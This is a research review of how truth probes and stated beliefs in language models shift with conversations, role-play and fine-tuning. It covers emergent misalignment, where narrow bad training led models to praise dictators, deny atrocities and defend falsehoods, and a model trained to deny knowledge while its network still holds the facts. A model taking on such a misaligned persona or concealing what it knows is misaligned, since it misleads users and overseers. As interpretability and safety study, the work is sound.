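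Contrast-consistent search had mixed results on the quirky models. When Mallen and colleagues used it on Alice's easy questions, the probes rarely followed the model's output in Bob's prompts, and they recovered 54% of the gap on his hard questions. The method's supposed advantage is that it can use questions nobody can label, but when the team gave it all the prompts, including Bob's, the share recovered fell to 15%. The method also fails in long conversations.

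Later methods have the same weakness. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeated the fictional-expert experiment on Mistral 7B and improved the probes' average accuracy by adjusting the activations separately for each cluster. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for consistent labels that predict one another. The method did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, because that preference was not prominent in the model.

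*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these methods on Llama 3.1 models. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Probes trained on labelled easy facts were also unreliable, and combining the two approaches helped only sometimes.

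## Readings of truth that reverse during a conversation

A conversation, including the model's own earlier replies, gives the model far more text to adapt to than the single questions in Mallen and colleagues' experiments. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth probe still works as a conversation grows, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. The probe often ended up rating false answers about the subject under discussion as true and true answers as false.

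### Scoring both possible answers

The team used a language model to write yes-or-no questions, balanced them so that "Yes" and "No" were right equally often, and removed ambiguous ones by hand. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences, like the look of red).

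At a chosen point in the conversation, the researchers added a question and supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". A linear probe then read the activations at the answer word. This gave them a reading for both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. They had trained the probe on generic questions to give true answers a high score and false answers a low one. For each question, the margin is:

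margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

The team added up the margins over a set of questions. In an invented example, the question is "Can chakras heal a broken bone?" and the true answer is "No". If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 at the start of a conversation, the margin is 5. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, the margin is −3, and the probe now ranks the false answer higher. If the conversation had instead lowered both scores by 4, the margin would still be 5, so a general drift toward "false" can't produce a negative margin.

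### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces opposite day and the model's scripted replies give wrong answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the Sun. On science questions the probe had not seen, the margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the scripted wrong answers. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B.

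Gemma answered as the game required, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the answer expected in context rather than the true one. Post-training rewards truthful replies, so in ordinary chats the two are nearly always the same, and the probe's original training questions could not show which it had learned to detect.

Lampinen and colleagues dealt with this by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, with labels that still followed the facts. The probe was retrained to rank true answers higher whether or not the model was supposed to give them. They also chose a layer where the probe did well on generic questions during the conversations they planned to study, which gave it a good chance of staying accurate.

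### Consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was part of a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions describe as energy centers in the body, and eventually describes itself as a god.

In both cases the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's subject turned negative. Retraining the probe had made little difference, since the original version gave similar results. The reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could read truth at all, from about a third of the way through the network. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

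| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on counting denials of experience as the factual answers, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and Gemma got all of them wrong after the conversation. But both question sets may be small, since the percentages would fit as few as 22 questions about consciousness and nine about chakras.

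The chakra conversation also lowered accuracy on identity questions, such as whether the model is a large language model, far more than on general facts. That makes sense if the drop depends on the character the model is playing, because a chatbot that calls itself a god describes itself differently but need not change its answers about physics.

### What makes the readings reverse

The readings reversed in much the same way whether the researchers replayed the scripted consciousness conversation or had Gemma write its own replies. When Gemma wrote the replies, the researchers kept the user's messages as close to the original as they could.

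The readings can also shift back. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the margin rose and fell with the side Gemma was speaking for. In a variation on the chakra conversation, the user ends by telling the model that it has been under evaluation and asking it to report any problems with its replies, and the scripted model criticizes what it said. This one exchange undid much of the shift, though the margin did not become positive again. It also reduced the margin on generic questions, which the researchers had not expected, but accuracy on those questions stayed at about 95%.

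Explicit fiction changed the readings much less than the other conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues tested conversations in which the user asks for a story and the model writes one. A story about a civilization inside the Sun barely changed the readings. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and shares its name with the model under test, changed them somewhat more.

Larger Gemma 3 models were more affected. The 12-billion-parameter version showed a somewhat weaker reversal than the 27-billion version, and the 4-billion version showed little change on the questions about either conversation, possibly because it makes less use of its context. The team could not repeat the main tests on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

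Contrast-consistent search was even less reliable. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly when no conversation came before them. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance, even on generic questions.

### Steering that works backwards

The main experiments don't show that the probe's direction affects what Gemma says, because the probe reads activations after the answer has appeared. To study cause and effect, Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe on the activations just before the answer to predict whether it would be "Yes" or "No". They then steered Gemma along that probe's direction.

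With no conversation, this intervention pushed Gemma toward answering "Yes", as intended. After the chakra conversation, it pushed Gemma's answers to the chakra questions toward "No". But on the consciousness questions, it had a similar effect with and without the conversation. A developer who finds that steering works in one long conversation therefore cannot assume that it will work in another.

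The team points out that this experiment concerns a different direction at a different position in the text, so it doesn't establish that the readings that reversed play a causal role. They also acknowledge that they studied few conversations and a narrow range of concepts, and that they don't explain the mechanism.

### Has the model changed its mind?

One explanation for the reversals is that Gemma came to believe what its character was saying. Beliefs should guide choices as well as answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models' choices and answers can both shift as text accumulates. They asked models for their positions before and after having them debate or read. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied a position.

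After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and unsafe requests, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. Stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political positions after reading long political texts, even though nobody was trying to persuade it. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political positions after doing its own research, which exposed it to shorter excerpts. This low rate suggests that random inconsistency explains little of the change in stated political positions, at least for GPT-5.

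These were mostly questions of value and policy, so a model could change its position without changing its view of any fact. Geng and colleagues also did not measure the models' internals. The general slant of the text seems to have been enough to move the models, so the relevant arguments may not have been the cause. In a test with three conservative texts and ten political topics, the team hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each topic, and Grok 4's stated positions still shifted in 83–90% of cases.

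Simple persuasion doesn't explain Gemma's readings well either. By the later turns of the two-sided argument, the context already contained the case for each side, yet the readings kept reversing as the speaker changed. Whatever Gemma's weights stored about chakras also stayed the same. If its belief changed, the change was in the activations and lasted only as long as the context supported it.

### Context as evidence about the speaker

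Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model is playing a role and its representations adjust to fit. This would explain why the readings change with the speaker in the argument, and why a replayed script reverses them as effectively as a conversation Gemma helped write.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a mathematical account of how a role could take hold. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely the model was to give that persona's answer to a new question. They treat each example as evidence that the persona is the one speaking, much as each proposition in Andreas's encyclopedia was evidence about its author. Steering changes how probable the persona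 was to begin with:

log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples. The team fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's behavior. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before.

If b is −8, γ is 2 and α is 0.5, the persona's probability without steering is 12% after nine examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 25. A model can therefore seem unaffected by a conversation for some time and then change quickly. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the halfway point from 16 examples to nine. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behavior.

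The "belief" in this account is about which persona is speaking, so it can change while the model's stored facts stay the same. That would also explain why readings for generic facts stay stable, since a believer in chakras and a skeptic agree about whether sound travels in space. A requested story is weak evidence about the speaker's own views, which may be why fiction had so little effect. But Bigelow and colleagues did not use truth probes or natural conversations. Their examples all pointed toward one persona, and they tested only fairly small models.

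Taking on a role doesn't always reverse a probe, however, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play can leave probe readings nearly unchanged.

### Does the probe track what fits?

The reversal may also come from the probe. After the chatbot has praised chakras for many turns, a sudden denial fits the conversation badly, and the probe may detect that mismatch. Retraining on opposite day doesn't rule out the probe as the cause, because everyone in that game knows that the answers are inverted, so the speaker's sincere view still matches the facts. A probe that tracked this sincere view would pass the opposite-day test and still reverse when the character sincerely believes in chakras.

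Probes respond to context that has no bearing on the truth. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a question, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June, followed by relevant premises and a proposed answer. One probe on Llama 2 7B behaved as a truth probe should, giving an average probability of 0.78 to answers the premises supported and 0.24 to answers they contradicted. The researchers then replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters. In probes trained without premises, these replacements typically moved the readings about as much as the real premises had. Training with premises reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

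Irrelevant text moved the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" about as much as it moved the probes' readings, so the probes are not the only source of the error. Schouten and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of another model, OLMo-7B, and found signs that post-training makes a model more likely to accept earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment.

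They also found some causal evidence. When they moved the activations for a premise toward "false" along a truth direction in Llama 2 13B, the probability of answers that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points. Claims about chakras that the model had accepted earlier in a conversation could affect its assessment of later ones in the same way. Accepted claims can't be the whole explanation, though, because the context in the two-sided argument contained assertions from both sides.

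*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives more direct support for the idea that probes track what fits. Tran trained probes to recognize correct answers in the first turn of trivia conversations, then applied them unchanged after the user's next message. When the user simply asked again and Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. The probe therefore seemed to follow whichever answer the model was sticking to. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B and did not hold up in four other models.

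After the user argued for a wrong answer, the AUROC of Tran's probe on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Tran also asked the model whether its own answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones as well after the user's argument (AUROC 0.86) as before it (0.85). The model still had information about which answers were right, although the probe had become much worse at detecting it. This favors the integrated picture, at least for one model and one short exchange.

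The truth signal may also move to a direction that the original probe doesn't cover. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the difference between a model's activations for true and false completions of a statement, both with and without supporting text, and compared the two results. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never fully aligned. Text that contradicted what a model had learned changed the direction more than text that agreed. The paper measured ordinary angles, which Ying and colleagues showed can exaggerate how differently two directions classify statements.

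*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that interrupting a conversation to ask what secret value a model has chosen adds text, which can produce a new internal state. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that an earlier belief has changed. Lampinen and colleagues accept that their questions might similarly prompt Gemma to change roles.

Researchers could narrow down the explanations by training one probe on both generic and subject-specific questions, asked before and after several conversations and always labeled according to the facts. They would then test it on a conversation about a new subject. A probe that tracked only what fits the conversation would fail, because the answers that fit are true for generic questions but false for questions about chakras. If the probe succeeded, Gemma's activations would still encode the truth while its character denied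 it. If it failed, the activations might not encode the truth, or might encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

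## What models hold true while playing a character

A model can represent a character's mistaken beliefs without playing that character. If a capable model is told "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", it answers blue when asked what Anna thinks and red when asked about the cup. How the model separates Anna's false belief from the fact is a baseline for comparison with role-play, where the model speaks as the person who is wrong.

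### One stored color and a switch

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, located this separation by swapping small parts of the activations between prompts. If h is the list of activations at one token of a prompt about a blue cup, and h′ is the matching list from a prompt about a red one, the swap is:

new activations = h + R·Rᵀ·(h′ − h)

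R has only a few columns (eight in one test), each a direction in activation space, so the swap replaces only the part of h that lies along those directions. The team kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted R to make the swap change the answer from blue to red as reliably as possible.

Steele and colleagues learned one set of directions at the color word using questions about Anna's belief, then tested the same directions on questions about reality. Depending on the model, the directions had 87–95% as much control over the reality questions as over the belief questions. They therefore seem to hold a color without marking whether it is the one in Anna's belief or the real one. The researchers call this a value slot.

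The model selects between the two colors at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took activations from a text about a different object in a different color and copied a few directions from them into the last token of the question about the cup. If the other text was about someone's belief, the model gave the color Anna believed the cup was. If it was about reality, the model gave the cup's real color. This worked every time, and the other text's color never appeared in the answer, so the directions carried a viewpoint, not a color. Steele and colleagues call these directions routers, and found separate ones for belief and reality. Deleting the belief router from OLMo-2-7B during normal operation cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and deleting the reality router cut its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. When a prompt ended with "The cup is", which names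 no viewpoint, the models usually gave the real color.

Model size matters when the belief has to be worked out. In one test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Three models with about 7 billion parameters correctly said that Carol thinks the cup is blue, whichever painter went last. Three models with about 3 billion were unreliable. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points with the order of events. Four worked examples removed that dependence, so part of the difference between the sizes comes from the prompt. On questions that contrast a belief with reality, however, similar examples raised a 7B model's accuracy to 95% but only taught the 3B model to rely on the order of the clauses. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026) describes how a model works out a belief like Carol's. The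 model marks who can see whom, then uses that mark to retrieve what the observed character did.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, extends the account to paintings, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, directions that controlled one of these contexts also controlled most of the others. Probes on Qwen2.5-3B could read both a cup's real color and its color in a painting with about 95% accuracy, so small models may keep both values but have trouble choosing between them.

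The companion paper also separated what a model reports from what it uses to reason. Under the prompt's sorting rule, blue and green objects went to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. One swap always changed the color Qwen2.5-3B reported but never changed who received the object. Another always changed who received the object but changed the reported color only 32% of the time. The two effects were less separate in a second model. If "belief" means a state that guides both answers and reasoning, a method that changes only the answer has not changed the belief.

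These results fit an integrated model that stores claims in a common form and selects among them. But the colors came from the prompt, so the experiments don't show that a model handles facts stored in its weights the same way. They also don't show what happens when the model speaks as Anna.

### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical characters because their errors are well documented and the model reliably knows the modern answer. For each character, they sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. Sturgeon and colleagues illustrate the four groups with Charles Darwin around 1882:

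| | Darwin would endorse | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two groups of falsehoods. If role-play changes what the model represents as true, a probe should score the claim about the aether as truer than before, but not the claim about the Sun's orbit. The team wrote 120 statements per group for each of 15 characters, ten of them real people and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the work on Qwen 3 8B.

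They induced the characters in four ways:

- **Prompting.** An instruction gives the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- **Examples in context.** Up to 32 questions and answers give biographical details in the first person without naming the character.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on 300 answers that another model wrote in character.
- **Character training.** The model trains to prefer answers that follow a written description of the character's voice and worldview over its own usual answers, and then trains on self-descriptions in character.

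The second method comes from *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which found that Llama 3.3 70B began to take on the described identity after about six facts. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, 32 facts produced the right identity in only half the answers, and did so much more often for famous people than for obscure ones. Prompting and fine-tuning produced it almost every time, so a small change in the probe's readings under those methods doesn't mean the model failed to take on the role.

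### Speaking as Darwin without believing him

The team put each probe's readings on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

An ordinary falsehood scores about 0 and an ordinary truth about 1. They also tested how firmly the model held each claim by placing it in the model's reply, having the user respond "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recording whether the model defended it. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

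| Training | Change in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 to +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to write fluently as Darwin but barely changed how strongly it treated the aether as false. When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned model replied as Darwin that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

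The model's own knowledge seems to affect which of its character's beliefs it gives up. Across the 15 characters, the fine-tuned models defended claims that are true today 65% of the time, but the characters' errors only 14% of the time. The prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, which could explain his reply, but modesty should affect all of a character's claims. The character also matters, because the models defended falsehoods only 0.5% of the time when the character would have rejected them.

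Even the lightest methods changed the probe's scores somewhat. Under prompting, scores fell for both groups of falsehoods, but those for the character's own errors fell by 0.86 less, in the probe's raw units. The gap was 0.46 with examples in context and 0.93 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also received the character prompt during this test, and the prompt alone accounts for most of their gap. These units differ from the table's calibrated scale, so a gap of 0.93 doesn't mean the model came close to accepting the claims.

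Character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama did. A probe retrained on them also gave lower scores to truths that the character's period rejected, which did not happen with the lighter methods. The table's probe figures for character training measure how much scores for the character's errors rose relative to the other falsehoods, so they are not strictly comparable with the other two rows. Ordinary fine-tuning shows no such rise when measured the same way at the deeper of the two layers.

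### What the probes may be picking up

A probe might detect whether a claim sounds old-fashioned instead of whether the model represents it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues checked this by training a classifier to separate the characters' errors from other falsehoods. The classifier was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. When they removed the classifier's direction from the activations of the character-trained models, 61% of the effect remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen, so the topic explained some of the effect but less than half.

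For the in-context method, the team replaced the biographical facts with encyclopedia facts of similar length, or with facts about the other characters. In Qwen, only the matching biography protected the character's errors. In Llama, facts about other characters produced about three quarters of the effect, and encyclopedia facts produced more than a third. The Llama figures appear to come from layer 30. The team reports that around this depth its probe, which was trained on bare statements, ranks statements in chat format no better than chance. At layer 56 the probe's AUROC on them is 0.92, so readings from that layer deserve more weight.

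The two kinds of test agree modestly. The fine-tuned models had a 7% chance of defending statements with probe scores one standard deviation below average, and a 27% chance of defending those one standard deviation above. This relationship held for 14 of the 15 characters. It could still reflect plausibility, since a plausible error should score higher on a probe and be easier to defend. When the team used the change in each statement's score during training instead of the score itself, the relationship weakened only slightly, which reduces this concern.

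### Emergent misalignment

The largest change in the table came from training that involved no historical character. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the experiment that revealed it, in which Betley and colleagues trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model seems to respond to what the code implies about the person who wrote it.

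Sturgeon and colleagues tested models trained on bad medical advice, using pairs of true and false statements in 13 categories. The models gave misaligned answers to 6–13% of open-ended questions. In Llama, false claims that deny historical atrocities rose by 0.29 on the calibrated scale, and praise for the people responsible rose by 0.27. The table shows the average of these two categories, 0.28. Conspiracy theories rose by 0.16 and ordinary factual errors by 0.01. Denial and praise also rose most in the two Qwen models, but the other categories varied. In Qwen 3 8B, the probe rated claims that AI should dominate humans as less true than before.

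Training had also changed the truth direction, so the team fitted a new probe to each misaligned model. When they used the original model's probe instead, the rise for atrocity denial in Llama was larger, at 0.48, so retraining the probe did not create the effect. The amount of training did not create it either. The team trained two Llama models with the same settings, one on 4,000 examples of Ada Lovelace's speech and the other on 4,000 examples of bad medical advice. The Lovelace model defended 2% of its false claims, while the medical advice model defended 49%.

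The 56% defense rate is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because it averages over all 13 categories and the misaligned models defended falsehoods at high rates in every one. These included ordinary errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", whose probe scores had barely changed. Llama defended true statements only 35% of the time, so it had not simply begun to defend every answer. It may have learned from confident bad advice to defend bad answers, regardless of what it represents as true. The probe is better evidence that its representation of the atrocities changed.

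A later experiment shows that the probe can mislead here too. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Models trained on wrong mathematics answers gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time when the training answers were slightly wrong, and over 60% of the time when they were most absurd. The trained models also gave wrong answers to new questions in the same subjects. A truth probe had more trouble telling those wrong answers from right ones, which suggests that the models' beliefs had shifted. Yet in multiple-choice questions the models still gave the right answer a higher probability, which suggests that they still knew it.

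Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. They then taught the model single false facts about current events, either by telling it to assert the fact or by describing a world in which the fact was true. The second approach produced less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Across the facts that the model had only been told to assert, misalignment was greater when a probe still separated the true version from the false one more clearly, with a correlation of 0.96. The first experiment found the opposite pattern, in which the most misaligned models were those whose probes separated right from wrong least well.

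Both teams could be right, because they tested different claims. Sturgeon and colleagues measured their models' beliefs about atrocities, which the medical training data did not discuss. They did not report whether the models still recognized the medical advice as bad.

### A new worldview or one already there?

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on Darwin leads the model to play a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes its worldview. But the content of the new worldview can't have come from the fine-tuning data. Bad medical advice contains nothing about Pol Pot, so if a model fine-tuned on it starts to defend him, it must have learned how to do so from earlier text. The fine-tuning could only have changed how readily the model takes that view.

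The same reasoning applies when training a model on outdated bird names makes it answer as if it were living in the 19th century, an effect Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. A list of such names suggests when its author lived, and the model can fill in what the list leaves out, such as Victorian politics and medicine, from what it learned in pretraining. Andreas's network similarly inferred an author's other views from the first few propositions. Berczi and colleagues got whole characters from a handful of facts without any training, so the weights had to contain those characters already. Ye and colleagues have since built an automated search that found 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects of this kind, across eight behaviors.

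Nadaf tested selection more directly on Qwen2.5-14B. He had the model read the same replies after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Before any harmful training, he used the differences in activations to find a few directions that were similar across four subjects. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions he had found to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't show that they are responsible only for the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

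*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced the source of such characters in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features connected with deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features connected with the Assistant's identity. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model misaligned or return a misaligned one nearly to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

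Selection may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. That might help explain why the misaligned models defended errors about capital cities, behavior that doesn't fit any particular villain.

If training mainly selects a character, a higher probe reading for atrocity denial still has two possible explanations. The model's single store of historical facts may have changed, or that store may still be correct while the probe reads the view of the new default speaker instead. Steele and colleagues' models gave the real color when a question named no viewpoint, but a misaligned model might default to the villain's viewpoint while the correct history remains available. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by asking the model what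 a historian would say and applying the probe to that answer.

### Why long conversations had a larger effect

A character prompt barely moved Llama's truth readings, yet a conversation about chakras reversed Gemma's. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short statements about science, history and the character's field | Yes-or-no questions about the conversation's subject, including the model's own consciousness |
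| Where the probe reads | End of a statement in the user's message | The answer "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply |
| Context | A description of the character, or biographical facts | Several turns in which the speaker argues for the claims |
| Comparison | Falsehoods the character accepts and falsehoods it rejects | True and false answers to the same question |
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |

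The choice of questions explains part of the difference. The right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who is speaking. Lampinen and colleagues label it "no" for the Assistant, but it is "yes" for Darwin, so a probe that reverses on this question may be tracking the truth about the character. The truth of claims about what chakras can do doesn't depend on the speaker, yet Gemma's readings reversed on those too.

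The position of the probe might also matter, because a "Yes" in the model's reply commits its character to a claim, while a statement in the user's message does not. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their measurements with the statements in the model's own turn and got similar results, so position alone probably doesn't explain the difference. However, they still used full statements rather than answers to questions.

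Their comparison could also have missed a reversal like Gemma's. A probe might score the aether higher than the Sun's orbit but still score both below the truth, which would not be a reversal. The equivalent test would pair "The continents drift" with "The continents are fixed" and check which scored higher after the model became Darwin. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuned models, where the characters' errors had an average calibrated score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the character accepted. The true claims scored higher, but the two sets of claims were not opposite answers to the same questions.

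The context probably matters most. A prompt that describes Darwin contains no argument that the aether exists, whereas the chakra conversation asserted its claims for many turns. The scripts also referred to Gemma by name, so the speaker whose views changed was the Assistant. When the model plays Darwin, it can attribute the aether to Darwin, as it attributes the blue cup to Anna, and keep its own record as the default. When Gemma itself seems to have come to believe in chakras, the model has no one else to attribute the belief to. This explanation would fit the weak effect of stories, which also attribute their claims to someone else, and it would fit emergent misalignment if that training changes the default speaker.

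One result appears to conflict with this explanation. The biographical facts in Sturgeon and colleagues' in-context method were in the first person and named nobody else, yet they affected the probe less than the prompt that named Darwin. The facts may have had less effect because they produced the right identity only half the time.

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B, and larger Gemma models reversed more than smaller ones. The two families may differ in some other way, but neither team ran its test on the other's main model.

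## Whether the network knows things its Assistant does not

The Assistant is a character that the model plays, just as it can play Darwin, so the network might contain a fact that the Assistant doesn't know, or represent as false something that the Assistant believes. A developer who questions or corrects the Assistant would then reveal or change only part of what the model represents.

### The author and the character

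The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues describes how the two might be related. On this account, pretraining teaches the network a distribution over characters, and post-training narrows it. Each training reply serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like:

P(persona | reply) ∝ P(reply | persona) · P(persona)

Suppose a base model gives equal odds to an Assistant who checks facts and one who guesses, and the one who checks is 1.25 times as likely to give an accurate reply. After 20 accurate replies, the odds are 1.25²⁰, or about 87 to 1, in favor of the Assistant who checks. The replies have taught the network that this character knows things, without necessarily teaching it any new facts.

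The result is still a distribution, and context can shift it further, as in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. Marks and colleagues therefore don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every conversation.

They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a novel. To predict the Assistant's replies, the network has to model what the Assistant believes. "What does the model believe?" then becomes two questions, what the Assistant believes and what the network represents.

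Marks and colleagues recommend predicting an AI assistant's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do, according to the beliefs of the network simulating it. A reader commented on their post that this attributes beliefs to the network after all, and suggested referring to the network's probabilities over personas instead. But those probabilities can't be enough, because a network that predicts a knowledgeable Assistant will give the boiling point of water still needs to get the number from somewhere.

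Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may not know the right figure, or may have some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. The first case corresponds to a network that knows something its character doesn't. They put the Assistant's well-known failure to count the Rs in "strawberry" in the second, because the network probably doesn't know the answer either.

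They also describe how training could create a gap in knowledge between a network and the character it plays. In their hypothetical example, a network has learned two characters, one who knows about events up to 2025 and one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play the first character as a liar, or it could switch to the second character whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, but the network still contains the results. An honest character therefore doesn't guarantee that a model reports what it has stored.

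Philosophers disagree about which entity counts as having the beliefs. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) favor either the model as it runs in a single conversation or a persona, which could be limited to one conversation or extend across many. They argue that the model as a whole is a poor candidate because its behavior varies too much between contexts to fit one coherent set of beliefs. They cite the reversals found by Lampinen and colleagues as evidence that even the representation of truth depends on the persona, but the probe may have tracked only what fitted the conversation.

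### Shoggoths and operating systems

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything outside the Assistant has agency, which roughly means preferring some outcomes and acting to bring them about. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network is more like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

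Other views fall in between. A simple mechanism might select which character the network plays in a way that serves some aim, such as keeping users engaged, even if no character has that aim. Or the network might simulate a human-like actor who plays the Assistant.

These views are about goals, so they don't settle what the network knows. An operating system with no goals could still contain facts that its characters don't know, just as a simulation contains the positions of objects that nobody in it has seen. A shoggoth could also share every factual belief with its mask and differ only in its goals.

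*On the functional self of LLMs* divides the possibilities differently, into a stable self that differs from the Assistant, a self identical to the Assistant, and no self beyond a collection of personas. Models give different answers about their goals and values when they reply in a format that post-training didn't cover. This hints at a self that differs from the Assistant, but it could also be a change of persona.

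Marks and colleagues looked at what chat models write outside the Assistant's turns. Given the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued it with formatting code, as if it were part of a computer file. A base model might do much the same. This result counts against a strong shoggoth view, because the output without the chat format showed no sign that the network was pursuing its own goals.

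In another test, a user's message said it would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference for the more pleasant task held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

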